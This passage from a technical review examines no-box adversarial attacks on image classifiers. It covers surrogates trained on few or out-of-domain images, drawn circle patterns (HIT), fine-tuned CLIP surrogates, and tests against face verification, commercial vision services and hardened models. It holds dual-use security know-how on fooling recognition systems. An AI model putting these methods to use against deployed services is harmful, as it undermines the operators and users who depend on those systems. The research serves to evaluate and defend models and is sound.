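Better training reduced the disadvantage of having no labels from 14 points to 2, with the same number of images. For the auto-encoders trained by adversarial restoration, the disadvantage was somewhat larger in harder tests (3.2 points at ε = 0.08 and 4.1 points against vision transformers). Neither auto-encoder comparison completely isolates the effect of labels, because removing them also changes the training task.

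Anyone can label twenty photographs in a minute or two, so a lack of labels is mostly a problem for an attacker who has collected thousands.

### Where the images come from

Sun and colleagues tested whether ETF needs images from the victim's own distribution. As the surrogate, they used a ResNet-50 already trained on STL-10, a dataset made for research on learning from unlabelled images, without training it further. The only images from ImageNet's distribution were two test pictures. Victim accuracy was 15.96%, lower than with the usual 1,000 ImageNet images, and they present this as success with out-of-distribution data.

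STL-10 is a poor choice for this purpose. According to TensorFlow, which distributes the dataset, all its images came from labelled examples on ImageNet, which is also the source of the victims' training images. The STL-10 images are smaller, at 96 × 96 pixels, and their classes are broader, but some may be the same photographs the victims were trained on, which a no-box attacker is not supposed to have.

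The collection is also fairly large. Its description on Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data, lists ten classes with 500 labelled training images each, plus 100,000 unlabelled images. Stanford, where the collection originated, calls the unlabelled part "very large". The labelled part alone has 5,000 images, five times as many as ETF's usual training set. The result of 15.96% is almost the same as the 15.83% ETF achieved with 5,000 ordinary ImageNet images, so there is no need to assume that the attack crossed into a new domain.

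The gain was uneven across victim models too. VGG-19's accuracy was 6.13% under attacks from the STL-10 surrogate, compared with 14.11% for the usual surrogate, but the STL-10 surrogate was less effective than the usual one against three of the seven victims. It was also a larger network, which may have separately affected the results.

Peng and colleagues used sources much further from ImageNet. They repeated the *PGA* attack with 4,000 paintings and with 4,000 photographs of flowers, training both the surrogate and the generator from scratch each time. The victims were the same fourteen ImageNet classifiers.

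| Training images | Success on convolutional victims | Success on transformers and perceptrons |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 from ImageNet | 71.39% | 47.50% |
| 2,000 from ImageNet | 67.59% | 42.51% |
| 4,000 flowers | 64.38% | 43.72% |
| 4,000 paintings | 62.42% | 41.71% |

On the convolutional victims, replacing the ImageNet images with flowers weakened the attack by 7 points and replacing them with paintings weakened it by 9, about twice the drop from halving the number of images. Flower images alone still fooled these victims, which classify things like dogs, washers and buses, more than half the time. On the other victims, flowers worked slightly better than the smaller ImageNet set.

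How much the image domain matters depends on the method. Changing the source barely affected the older generator training, which succeeded on 54.18% of attacks on convolutional victims with ImageNet images, 54.08% with flowers and 54.02% with paintings. The new method beat it by 17.2 points with ImageNet images but only 8.4 with paintings, so about half of the larger lead seems to depend on having images like the victim's. Another older generator method, GAPF, succeeded on 56.36% of attacks with paintings but only 46.06% with flowers, which Peng and colleagues attribute to over-fitting.

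Malik and colleagues found the same with far larger collections. They trained a single auto-encoder on each of three collections, the COCO photographs, paintings and comics, then attacked ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the accuracy of the convolutional victim models at ε = 0.08, with the twenty-image surrogates for comparison.

| Training images | Rotation | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 COCO photographs | 35.72% | 43.60% |
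| 79,000 paintings | 30.48% | 44.42% |
| 50,000 comics | 39.16% | 52.65% |
| 20 ImageNet images per surrogate | 40.37% | 39.14% |

With the rotation task, surrogates trained on paintings worked better than those trained on photographs. This shows that using paintings doesn't make the attack much weaker, but not that paintings are better, because the painting collection was about twice as large. Even against DETR, an object detector trained on COCO, the surrogate trained on paintings lowered the score to 11.9, compared with 14.6 for the surrogate trained on COCO photographs.

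Comics were the worst source for both tasks, but how much worse depended heavily on the training method. With the 2020 version of the rotation task, victim accuracy was 62.46% for comics and 38.47% for COCO, a gap of 24 points. Adversarial restoration reduced the gap to 3.4 points. This fits the idea that training on perturbed pictures stops a network from relying on fine details, which probably differ a lot between printed comics and photographs.

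In all these tests, the victim's domain is ImageNet or COCO. *CDTA* instead varied the victim's domain while keeping the same ImageNet surrogate, and success ranged from 28% on flowers to 94% on food. Flower pictures can be good training data for attacking an ImageNet classifier, even though a flower classifier is hard to attack with an ImageNet surrogate. Some of that asymmetry may come from the victims' tasks rather than from the pictures.

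### Whether the surrogate has seen the attacked picture

An attacker always has the picture they want to alter, so they can put it in the training set without extra access, but they have to train new surrogates for new pictures.

Li and colleagues always included the attacked picture among the training images, and so did Malik and colleagues in their twenty-image tests. Neither study compared this with training on twenty images that exclude it, so nobody knows how much the success of these small auto-encoders depends on it. This would be easy to test by replacing the attacked picture with another of the same class and changing nothing else.

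Other methods clearly work without training the surrogate on the images being attacked. Peng and colleagues trained on paintings or flowers and attacked ImageNet pictures, so the two sets can't have overlapped. A single ETF surrogate was trained on two images, so at most two of the 1,000 pictures it was used to attack can have been in its training set, yet it still removed 41% of the victim models' correct answers.

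ETF's test on 5,000 pictures supports the same conclusion. If the surrogate had its usual 1,000 training images, at least 4,000 of the attacked pictures were not in its training set, yet ETF did slightly better than on the smaller set. The attack on the whole network became weaker, perhaps because the deep layers had memorised some of the attacked pictures while the shallow layers had learned textures that also occur in other pictures.

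### Combinations that remain untested

Each study varied some of the four factors and left others alone.

| Study | Number of images | Labels | Source | Attacked picture in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 2 to 20, and some larger sets | With and without | ImageNet | Yes |
| Malik and colleagues | 2 to 20, or at least 40,000 | With and without in the small sets | ImageNet for the small sets; COCO, paintings and comics for the large ones | Yes in the small sets, no in the large ones |
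| Sun and colleagues | 2 to 10,000 | With and without, at 1,000 images | ImageNet, and STL-10, which comes from it | Not needed |
| *PGA* | 2,000 and 4,000 | Without | ImageNet, paintings and flowers | No for paintings and flowers |

The tests with the fewest images all took them from ImageNet's validation set, the victims' own benchmark. The tests with images from clearly different sources used at least 4,000. Similarly, research on targeted attacks, which try to make the victim give one particular wrong label, usually takes its extra images from the victim's own training or test data. *S4ST* (2024) criticises this as data leakage. Jalwana and colleagues have proposed a framework for measuring how much transfer attacks gain from the victim's data and from knowing its number of classes, but other factors also matter to a no-box attacker.

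No study found so far varies all four factors together, and their separate effects can't be added up. The comics were almost useless with one training method and nearly as good as photographs with another, and labels improved results by 14 points with one method and 2 with another. These results therefore can't be used to calculate how well an attack would work with twenty unlabelled pictures from another domain that do not include the one under attack.

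## Attacks that train no small surrogate: drawn patterns and downloaded models

Two other kinds of attack serve as controls for whether an attacker needs to train a small surrogate at all, which comparing small surrogates with each other cannot show. Hybrid Image Transformation (HIT), the training-free attack by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, uses a perturbation drawn with plotting software. *MF-CLIP* starts from a large public model. If a few drawn circles fool a victim as often as a surrogate trained on twenty photographs does, the surrogate's success is weak evidence that it learned anything about the victim. Few attackers would bother to train their own surrogate if a downloaded model did far better.

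### Swapping the fine detail of a picture

Blurring a picture removes its edges and textures but keeps its broad areas of colour. Subtracting the blurred copy from the original leaves only this fine detail. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested ten classifiers on the two parts separately. The classifiers recognised almost every picture after a light blur, but when the blur was stronger they did better on the fine detail alone, even though it looks mostly black to a person. In an early layer of Inception-v3, feature maps that responded mainly to fine detail outnumbered the others by three to one. Sun and colleagues had attacked shallow layers for much the same reason, but their attack needed a surrogate.

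HIT blurs the original and adds fine detail from a drawn pattern:

$$x^{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left(x * G + \lambda \cdot (x^p - x^p * G)\right)$$

Here x is the original picture and xᵖ is the pattern. The operation * G blurs the picture by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. λ sets the strength of the drawn detail.

At ε = 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, a pixel with value 120 and blurred value 110 must stay between 104 and 136. If the pattern's fine detail at that point is +60, the sum is 170, and clipping lowers it to 136. If the detail is −60, the sum is 50, and clipping raises it to 104. The blur makes no difference in either case, because the pixel would reach the same limit without it. The blur matters where the drawn detail is weak. A detail of +3 gives 113 with the blur and 123 without it.

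The filter covers 17 × 17 pixels and has a standard deviation of 4, and λ is 1. The standard pattern is a set of twelve concentric circles, shrunk to a tile of 50 × 50 pixels and repeated in a 6 × 6 grid. The same pattern works for every picture. The attacker needs no labels, no other photographs and no gradients.

### Which patterns work

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues expected a good pattern to be repeating, dense and regionally homogeneous, meaning that neighbouring pixels change together. To test this, they compared noise that moves each value up or down at random with noise that moves a whole row in the same direction. The row noise fooled the victims more often at every strength, and its lead grew as the noise covered more pixels.

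To test the effect of repetition, they varied the number of tiles. The table gives the mean success rate against the ten victim models, using circles at ε = 16, with and without the initial blur.

| Tiles | Without blurring the original | With blurring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 58.91% | 64.76% |
| 2 × 2 | 76.97% | 80.44% |
| 3 × 3 | 81.83% | 85.19% |
| 4 × 4 | 83.43% | 87.40% |
| 5 × 5 | 84.41% | 88.45% |
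| 6 × 6 | 84.72% | 88.67% |

Going from one tile to nine added 20 points, but going from nine to 36 added only 3.5. Even smaller tiles can weaken the attack, probably because shrinking the drawing blurs its lines. The initial blur added about 3 to 6 points at every tile size.

Density had a similar effect. Success rose quickly as the number of circles increased, levelled off after eight and peaked at twelve. Raising λ from 1 to 10 did not increase success. The researchers suggest that the victims' activation functions may be responsible, but clipping is a simpler explanation, since many pixels may already be at their limit.

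Circles usually worked better than squares and diamonds. They also changed the features in the networks' middle layers more, but that only restates the advantage, and the researchers leave the cause open.

The kind of fine detail matters. When the detail came from one of four photographs instead of a drawing, mean success was between 26% and 39%, even though some of the photographs were rich in texture.

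### How a faint pattern takes over

Under HIT, the victim models often mistook images for shower curtains. This label made up 76% of ResNet-152's errors and 48% of MobileNet-v2's. Photographs of shower curtains often contain rows of similar rings. The pattern therefore hides the original's edges and also supplies the features of something else.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, had studied this kind of takeover in a universal perturbation, a single perturbation that fools a network on most pictures. They computed theirs from the gradients of VGG-16. At ε = 10, it changed the network's answer for 97.4% of pictures, and 90.1% of all pictures received the label "brain coral". Random noise changed 42.7% of the answers but led to the brain coral label for only 0.1% of pictures, so the label does not result from just any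 disturbance.

They compared the features of an attacked picture with those of the photograph alone and of the perturbation alone. The attacked picture's features were closer to the photograph's in the first few layers, but closer to the perturbation's in most of the later ones. A perturbation that a person barely notices can therefore determine most of what the deep layers respond to. The pictures that resisted the attack tended to be ones that already had strong edges or repeating content. These measurements used a computed perturbation, but the shower curtains suggest that drawn circles work in a similar way.

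### The claim to beat the auto-encoders by 29 points

At ε = 25.5, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report a mean success rate of 98.13% for HIT and 68.74% for the best auto-encoders of 2020, a lead of 29.39 points. The two figures come from different images, sets of victim models and ways of counting, but we can work out which way each difference biases the comparison.

HIT's average covers ten victim models, two more than the auto-encoders' average. The extra two, ShuffleNet and SqueezeNet, were the easiest for HIT to attack, at 99.56% and 99.63%. Without them, HIT's mean is 97.77%, so they slightly inflated its lead.

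The difference in counting had a larger effect, in the opposite direction. The 68.74% includes the 12.45% of pictures that the auto-encoders' victim models misclassified before the attack, whereas HIT was tested only on pictures that its victim models had classified correctly.

| Basis of comparison | HIT | Auto-encoders | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 98.1% | 68.7% | 29.4 points |
| Same eight victim designs | 97.8% | 68.7% | 29.0 points |
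| Same eight designs, correct answers removed | 97.8% | 64.3% | 33.5 points |

The selection of pictures probably also understates HIT's lead. A picture that ten networks all recognise is likely to be easy, and easy pictures should be harder to spoil. HIT could gain at most 2.2 points from a fairer selection, but the auto-encoders might have done noticeably worse on HIT's pictures than on their own.

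The comparison is also biased in HIT's favour, by an unknown amount at ε = 25.5, because Zhang, Zhang and colleagues chose the pattern's shape, tile size and density using the same ten victims as in the final comparison. They tried three shapes to avoid cherry-picking, but reported most of the later results only for circles, the shape that had done best. A no-box attacker can't tune a pattern on the victim, and tuning it on downloaded models would require the models that HIT is supposed to do without. The choice of settings can matter a great deal, since a single large tile would have done 24 points worse at ε = 16. Li and colleagues also tried different numbers of decoders on their final victims, but that choice made a difference of less than 3 points.

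Zhang, Benz and colleagues provide a fairer comparison because they tested simpler patterns against the same eight victim designs as the auto-encoder study, with the same perturbation limit and measure. The table gives mean victim accuracy at ε = 25.5. For the last column, they first removed the picture's fine detail with a Fourier transform, which serves the same purpose as HIT's blur.

| Pattern | Added to the original | Added after removing fine detail |
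|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 67.3% | 48.1% |
| Horizontal stripes | 35.9% | 33.1% |
| Vertical stripes | 32.3% | 28.4% |
| Checkerboard | 25.3% | 20.8% |

The best auto-encoders reduced victim accuracy to 31.26%. The checkerboard in the last column beat them on all eight victims, by about 10 points on average but only one point on the wide ResNet. Horizontal stripes did slightly worse than the auto-encoders in both columns. A drawn pattern can beat the surrogates of 2020, but a lead of 30 points requires a particularly good pattern.

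Plain noise was a stronger attack than perturbations computed on the small classifiers, leaving victim accuracy at 67.3% rather than 81.29%. Noise combined with the removal of fine detail left it at 48.1%, within three points of the result from auto-encoders trained on jigsaws and rotations. The two studies may have used different pictures, so small gaps between their results mean little, but much of the damage at this limit apparently requires no knowledge of any network.

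Later small surrogates do better, and are about as good as a checkerboard, though still well behind HIT's circles. The auto-encoders trained by adversarial restoration removed 71.5% of correct answers at this limit, and ETF removed 74.1% with 1,000 images. The checkerboard removed about 76%, assuming its pictures were as easy as those in the auto-encoder study.

### HIT against surrogates trained on ImageNet

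Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also compared HIT with standard transfer attacks at ε = 16. The strongest transfer attack combined momentum, random resizing and a method that spreads each step over a patch of pixels. Run for ten steps on a ResNet-152, it had a mean success rate of 88.84%, compared with 88.67% for HIT. The transfer average excludes ResNet-152 as a victim, because attacking the surrogate itself would be a white-box attack. On the same nine victims, HIT averages 88.79%, so the two attacks are effectively tied.

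HIT beat the transfer attack on six of the nine victims, including Inception-v3 (90.37% against 77.90%). The transfer attack did far better on the wide ResNet (97.80% against 79.26%), a close relative of its surrogate. Its success depended heavily on the choice of surrogate, and was only about 66% when the attack was computed on VGG-19 or Inception-v3. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim can't tell which surrogate will suit it, but HIT doesn't require that choice. HIT also changed labels returned by Google Cloud Vision and fooled some hardened classifiers.

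All ten victims were convolutional networks, so the tie may not extend to vision transformers. The generator attack in *PGA*, for example, did much worse on transformers and perceptrons than on convolutional networks. The transfer attacks in the comparison also date from 2020 or earlier.

A further test used classifiers that distinguish species of birds, models of cars or types of aircraft, with ε lowered to 10. HIT succeeded 38.85% of the time. The test also included four other attacks, each computed with either a VGG-19 or a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, and HIT beat seven of these eight combinations. Only *Beyond ImageNet Attack* with the ResNet-152 did better, at 48.05%. That attack trains a generator on 1.2 million pictures, and with the VGG-19 it reached 35.50%. HIT's success rate ranged from 24.53% on one bird classifier to 64.95% on one car classifier.

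HIT's drop from 88.67% to 38.85% reflects both the smaller limit and the different victims. Better patterns may do well even at this limit. Mou, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *No-Box Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Image Classifiers via Artificial Textures*, report 80% success at ε = 10 with textures that are the same for every picture. They describe universal perturbations as unexplored in the no-box setting, overlooking the checkerboard of 2021. Existing transfer attacks also improved when they started from these textures. An attacker can therefore combine a drawn pattern with a surrogate, and a small surrogate might benefit in the same way.

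HIT's designers consider its pictures less conspicuous than those of competing attacks, but they support this only with sample pictures and did not test what viewers noticed.

### Fine-tuning a downloaded model

Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing Foundation Models as Surrogate Models*, the first version of *MF-CLIP*, asked which public model makes the best surrogate. CLIP, which learned to match pictures with text from 400 million pairs, seemed a natural candidate. The victim models were a ResNet-18, an EfficientNet-B0 and a RegNetX, trained to recognise either 37 breeds of cats and dogs or different models of car. The researchers attacked each surrogate's features with a single FGSM step at ε = 16. The table gives the mean success rate for three surrogates with the ResNet-50 design.

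| Surrogate | Mean success |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 7.71% |
| CLIP, unmodified | 4.37% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 13.47% |

Unmodified CLIP did worse than the ImageNet model, despite being trained on far more pictures. Zhang, Sang and colleagues plotted its features and found cats clearly separated from dogs but little space between breeds. CLIP has no classification layer for the attacker to target, so the attack has to disturb the features directly. If the features of two breeds hardly differ, their gradient gives little indication of how to turn one breed into the other.

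Face recognition has a similar problem, because a system must tell apart people it never saw in training. The solution there is a margin-based loss, which keeps pushing classes apart even after the network can distinguish them. *MF-CLIP* fine-tunes CLIP with one called ArcFace. It gives each class a direction in feature space and measures the angle α between a picture's features and each class direction. In its usual form, with y for the correct class, m for the margin and s for a scaling factor, the loss is:

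$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s \cos(\alpha_y + m)}}{e^{s \cos(\alpha_y + m)} + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{s \cos \alpha_j}}$$

Suppose there are two breeds, s is 10, and a picture's features lie 40 degrees from the right breed and 60 degrees from the wrong one. Without a margin, the loss is only 0.07, because the features are already closer to the right breed. A margin of 30 degrees raises the 40 degrees to 70, which is more than the 60 degrees to the wrong breed. The loss rises to 1.77, so training keeps pulling the features towards the right breed.

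*MF-CLIP* needs labelled pictures for fine-tuning and by default uses the ones it will attack, none of which are in the victim's training set. The auto-encoder method of 2020 also included the attacked picture in training. The first comparison fine-tuned only CLIP on the labelled pictures. Fine-tuning the ImageNet model on them might have helped it too, so the gain cannot be credited to CLIP's large training set alone.

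The later version of *MF-CLIP* replaced the single FGSM step with a neural network (a U-Net) that generates the perturbation. It kept the three victim designs but used seven datasets: flowers, cars, pets, food, scenes, satellite images and human actions. It also used the fine-tuned CLIP as the surrogate for four recent transfer attacks, of which DeCowA was the strongest. The table gives mean success over the seven datasets, measured as the points of accuracy the victim loses, a stricter measure than its total error rate.

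| Victim | DeCowA with fine-tuned CLIP | *MF-CLIP* |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 28.1 | 53.6 |
| RegNetX | 28.8 | 59.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 22.5 | 54.5 |

The paper concludes that improving the surrogate's ability to separate classes is more effective than working only on the attack algorithm. But both columns use the fine-tuned CLIP as surrogate, and *MF-CLIP* still does about twice as well, so the generator must account for much of its success. Results also depended strongly on the dataset. *MF-CLIP* lowered the victims' accuracy by about 92 points on satellite images but only 28 on human actions.

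In another test, on ImageNet pictures, the same three victim designs lost between 57 and 60 points, while a vision transformer lost 25. With DeCowA, the three designs lost 26 to 28 points and the transformer about 10.

Although CLIP was pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs, the attack's success still depended on how many pictures the attacker had from the victim's domain. Fine-tuning CLIP on all the available flower pictures gave success rates of 47% to 61% on the three victims. Fine-tuning on a tenth of them, 199 pictures or fewer than two per class, gave 21% to 30%. If the attack still covered the whole test set, part of this drop may have occurred because CLIP had not seen most of the attacked pictures during fine-tuning on the smaller sample.

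*MF-CLIP* was also compared with AGS, which trains its own surrogate from scratch on unlabelled images. In one set of tests, *MF-CLIP* lowered the accuracy of RegNetX and ResNet-18 by about three times as many percentage points as AGS did. AGS still came second against both models, ahead of several newer transfer attacks, some of which slightly raised the models' accuracy.

### Should a no-box attacker have a downloaded model?

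Banning pre-trained models looks artificial, because anyone with an internet connection can download one. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) argue in *PubDef* that attacks through public surrogates will become the most common kind against security-sensitive applications. They consider the white-box attacker assumed in most earlier research unrealistic, and they designed a defence specifically against public surrogates. They tested it with 24 public models and 11 attack algorithms on three datasets. On ImageNet, it kept 62% accuracy under the strongest transfer attack, compared with 36% for the best model trained on adversarial examples.

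The case for excluding large-scale training data and models trained on it is that this isolates what a little data can do. If *MF-CLIP* fools a flower classifier after fine-tuning on 199 pictures, nobody can tell how much of the success came from those pictures and how much from CLIP's original training. Li and colleagues excluded both, so they could attribute differences between their surrogates to how each had learned from the same twenty images. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues would exclude even those twenty, because collecting a few pictures may be infeasible in some security-sensitive applications. Pictures of washers and frogs are easy to collect, though the objection may hold for some private or restricted data.

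The first position describes real attackers more convincingly, because someone who wants to fool a classifier has no reason to refuse a free model. But downloading one helps much less when the victim has a specialised task. A single FGSM step on an ImageNet model lowered the accuracy of the pet and car classifiers by only 7.71 points at ε = 16, while HIT fooled three other car classifiers 43% of the time at ε = 10. The comparison is rough because the victims and measures differed, but it suggests that an attacker without labelled pictures for fine-tuning may lose little by not downloading a model. A privately trained surrogate might also get past a defence designed around public ones.

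The ban on pre-trained models makes sense as a rule for experiments, but it needs a second control, because almost any strong perturbation does some damage. A study of small surrogates should therefore also test noise and a drawn pattern at the same perturbation limit, and count only the additional damage as evidence of what the surrogate learned. By this standard, the prototypical auto-encoders of 2020 did learn something useful from their twenty pictures, since they clearly beat noise, although a checkerboard would have been a more effective attack.

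## Tests on commercial services and hardened models

Nearly all the victim models tested so far have been ordinary classifiers that researchers downloaded and ran themselves. Evidence about other kinds of system is much scarcer and varies a lot in quality.

### Ten photographs of two people

A face verification system decides whether two photographs show the same person. It turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and accepts the pair if the cosine similarity of the two embeddings is above a threshold.

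Li and colleagues attacked two such systems, FaceNet and CosFace, with 2,110 photographs of more than 400 people. The photographs came from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test collection, and neither system had trained on them. Each surrogate was an auto-encoder trained on ten photographs of two people.

The attack loss changed too. The version for ImageNet measured distances between pictures, but a verification system only looks at the direction of an embedding. A perturbation that made the embedding longer without turning it would achieve nothing. Li and colleagues therefore replaced distance with cosine similarity. Let e(x) be the output of the surrogate's third-from-last layer for picture x. The attack maximises:

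$$L'_{\text{adversarial}} = -\log \frac{\exp\left(\lambda \cos\left(e(x_i), e(\tilde{x}_i)\right)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\lambda \cos\left(e(x_i), e(\tilde{x}_j)\right)\right)}$$

As before, x̃ᵢ is the positive prototype, here a photograph of the same person, and the sum also includes photographs of the other person. Suppose λ is 1 and each person has one prototype. If the face starts with a similarity of 0.9 to its own prototype and 0.2 to the other, the loss is 0.40. If the attack changes these similarities to 0.3 and 0.6, the loss rises to 0.85.

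A verification system's error rate depends on its threshold, so Li and colleagues drew receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves, which plot the share of genuine pairs a system accepts against the share of false pairs it accepts at every threshold. A strong attack lowers the whole curve. On FaceNet, the prototypical surrogates lowered it the most, even more than a surrogate trained on a large collection of faces. They claim this only for FaceNet, and they published the curves without a summary statistic, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

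Among the unlabelled surrogates, rotation worked best and jigsaw training failed altogether. Li and colleagues attribute the jigsaw failure partly to the distortion of facial structures. They had aligned the faces beforehand, so cutting a picture into four tiles probably splits the nose and separates the eyes from the mouth, whereas rotation keeps the face intact. But jigsaw training worked on pictures of frogs and washers, which were cut up in the same way, so distortion is unlikely to be the full explanation.

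### Clarifai's celebrity recogniser

The same study has the only measured success rate against a commercial service for a surrogate trained on ten photographs. The service was a system for naming celebrities from Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition, and it recognised all the clean photographs in the test. The table gives the system's accuracy after attacks made with this surrogate and, for comparison, with ArcFace, a surrogate trained on millions of images.

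| Perturbation limit | Auto-encoders, 10 photographs each | ArcFace, millions of images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.40% | 14.29% | 1.1 points |
| 0.08 | 33.67% | 21.85% | 11.8 points |

The paper's abstract mentions only the first row and calls the two attacks "on par". They are at a limit of 0.1, where both removed about 85% of the correct answers, which left little room for a difference. When the limit dropped to 0.08, Clarifai's accuracy rose by 18 points against the auto-encoders but by fewer than 8 against ArcFace. The large surrogate seems more effective when the limit is small, as it also is on ImageNet. The gap may be wider still at limits where people would hardly notice the changes, but nobody has tested this on Clarifai.

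The comparison probably favors the auto-encoders even at 0.1, because their perturbations used the intermediate level attack, while the large surrogates in this study used plain I-FGSM. There is also no result for noise or a drawn pattern, so some of the damage may be unrelated to what the surrogates learned about faces.

Any wrong name counted as a success in the ten-photograph attack on Clarifai, so the attack shows that someone could hide a celebrity's identity from the service, but not that they could impersonate one. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) reports that the service distinguishes more than 10,000 people. Trying to make it return one particular celebrity's name took about 20,000 queries per picture in that study, which found the service more robust than the researchers' own face recogniser.

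### Other commercial services

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested HIT, their attack with drawn circles, on Google Cloud Vision at ε = 16. They show examples but give no success rate. For one photograph of a fish, the service's labels changed from "Fish", "Fin", "Seafood", "Ray-finned fish" and "Marine biology" to "Reptile", "Turtle", "Terrestrial animal", "Pattern" and "Art". The first three new labels are wrong, but "Pattern" and "Art" are arguably right because the attack adds a pattern to the picture.

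Success rates on commercial services are not difficult to measure, and several papers have tested such services using attacks with ordinary, fully trained surrogates. *StyLess* (2023) tested Google's service with 1,000 pictures altered using a ResNet-50, and changed the top label of 75.6% with an existing attack and 85.2% with its own. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reached a 91% success rate on 100 pictures at ε = 12, using 20 surrogates and about three queries per picture. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) tested Baidu's service with only 60 pictures.

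Counting any change of top label as a success is also generous. Amazon's service, for example, labelled a clean picture of a baseball "Sports" first, with "Baseball" further down the list. An attack that reversed their order would count as successful, even though the new top label would arguably be better.

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) came closest to a small-data test on live services in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, and they used a stricter measure of success. They reviewed each service's answers by hand and listed the acceptable labels for each class. An attack succeeded only if no acceptable label appeared with enough confidence. They trained some ResNets from scratch and others from a network pretrained on all of ImageNet, using about 4,000 photographs from ten ImageNet classes. They combined these with nine attack algorithms and sent each service 200 altered pictures per combination.

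| Service | Mean misclassification rate |
|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% |
| AWS Rekognition (Amazon) | 7.1% |
| Aliyun (Alibaba) | 6.4% |

Mao and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the services, because they used few classes and drew up the lists of acceptable labels themselves. The averages also include algorithms that minimize the perturbation, and these transfer poorly. Their regression gives about 31% against Google for FGSM on a surrogate trained from scratch.

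Starting from a network trained on all of ImageNet made the surrogates much more accurate but weakened the attack, lowering the misclassification rate by 1.8 points. In a separate test on recognising gender, it helped by one or two points. So a no-box attacker with 4,000 pictures may lose little by lacking a pre-trained model, at least with simple attacks. But Mao and colleagues attacked whole classifiers, which Sun and colleagues found to be a poor use of a small surrogate, so these rates probably understate what a method designed for small data could do.

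That remains a guess, because no later test of a few-image method on a live service has been found. ETF, *PGA* and the auto-encoders trained by adversarial restoration all seem untested on live services.

Even a good success rate on a live service would leave practical questions open. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco et al., 2025) proposes judging attacks on whether they survive image compression, escape automatic detection and go unnoticed by people. In laboratory tests, HIT still worked after JPEG compression at a quality setting of 75 and after a light blur. A much heavier blur removed the thin lines of the small tiles but not the thick lines of a single large tile.

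### Adversarially trained victims

The standard way to harden a classifier is adversarial training, in which it learns from attacked pictures instead of clean ones. At each step, the trainer runs an attack such as PGD on the current network, then adjusts the parameters θ so that the network classifies the attacked pictures correctly:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon_{\text{train}}} J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

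The training strength ε_train is the largest perturbation added to images during the network's training. A higher value makes the network harder to fool but less accurate on unperturbed images.

Li and colleagues briefly report that their auto-encoders lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet to 39.24%, compared with 54.12% for the small-classifier baseline. They conclude that ordinary adversarial training is not a secure defence. But they give neither the victim's clean accuracy nor the training strength, and hardened models often have low clean accuracy, so the figure means little by itself. (By coincidence or by a slip, 39.24% is also the paper's result for a different attack on ordinary victims.)

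Sun and colleagues attacked three versions of a ResNet-50 with 1,000 pictures at ε = 0.1. The "full-data surrogate" is an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on all of ImageNet and attacked with PGD.

| Training strength | Clean accuracy | ETF, 1,000 images | Auto-encoders of 2020 | Full-data surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 69.43% | 16.97% | 24.53% | 8.20% |
| 4/255 | 55.62% | 29.13% | 39.62% | 48.11% |
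| 8/255 | 41.68% | 26.14% | 35.87% | 38.24% |

The full-data surrogate was clearly the strongest against the ordinary victim but the weakest against both hardened victims. At a training strength of 4/255, it removed only 13.5% of the correct answers, compared with 28.8% for the auto-encoders and 47.6% for ETF. At 8/255, the shares were 8.3%, 13.9% and 37.3%, respectively.

The auto-encoders' 39.62% is close to the 39.24% that Li and colleagues reported. If their victim resembled the one trained at 4/255, the small classifier's perturbations barely lowered the victim's accuracy, since 54.12% is almost the same as clean accuracy.

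Adversarial training protected the victim, since every attack removed a smaller share of its correct answers. But the victim trained at 8/255 classified fewer attacked pictures correctly than the one trained at 4/255, whichever surrogate the attacker used, because it was much less accurate on clean pictures. The attack limit of 0.1 was more than six times the weaker training strength and more than three times the stronger one. A white-box attack at this limit reduced both hardened victims to less than 1% accuracy.

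Sun and colleagues do not explain the reversal. One hypothesis is that attacks on the two surrogates disturb different features. PGD on the full-data surrogate may exploit very fine details, which a hardened victim has learned not to rely on. A surrogate trained on few images may have learned mostly coarser edges and textures, which even a hardened victim relies on. Awad and colleagues' results for robust victims are consistent with this hypothesis.

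A simpler possible explanation is that the few-image attacks change the picture more. An attack that changes every pixel value by the maximum allowed makes a much larger total change than one that leaves many values alone. In tests on commercial services, Mao and colleagues found that the total size of a perturbation was far more closely related to success than the largest single change. Sun and colleagues do not report the total size for the attacks in this test. Measuring it and adding a run with plain noise would be an easy way to check this explanation.

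### Drawn patterns against hardened models

HIT did much worse against hardened models than ETF did in the test above. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tried HIT on three adversarially trained networks from a project on feature denoising, which adds filters inside a network to clean up its features. At ε = 16, HIT raised the networks' error rates from 14.52%, 11.50% and 8.72% to 20.68%, 16.45% and 13.64%. These increases of about 5 or 6 points were far smaller than on ordinary networks. The strongest transfer attack in the comparison, computed on four ordinary networks together, added only about 3 or 4 points.

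Three other networks had a weaker form of hardening, in which they were trained on perturbations computed on other, fixed networks. HIT made them misclassify 61.13%, 61.86% and 47.72% of the pictures. On these networks, the transfer attack did better than HIT, by 8 to 9 percentage points on each.

These results also depended on tuning. Small tiles work best on ordinary victims but do badly on hardened ones, so Zhang, Zhang and colleagues enlarged them, choosing one size for each type of defence by testing on the same six networks. A no-box attacker could not pick the right size without at least knowing the victim's type of defence.

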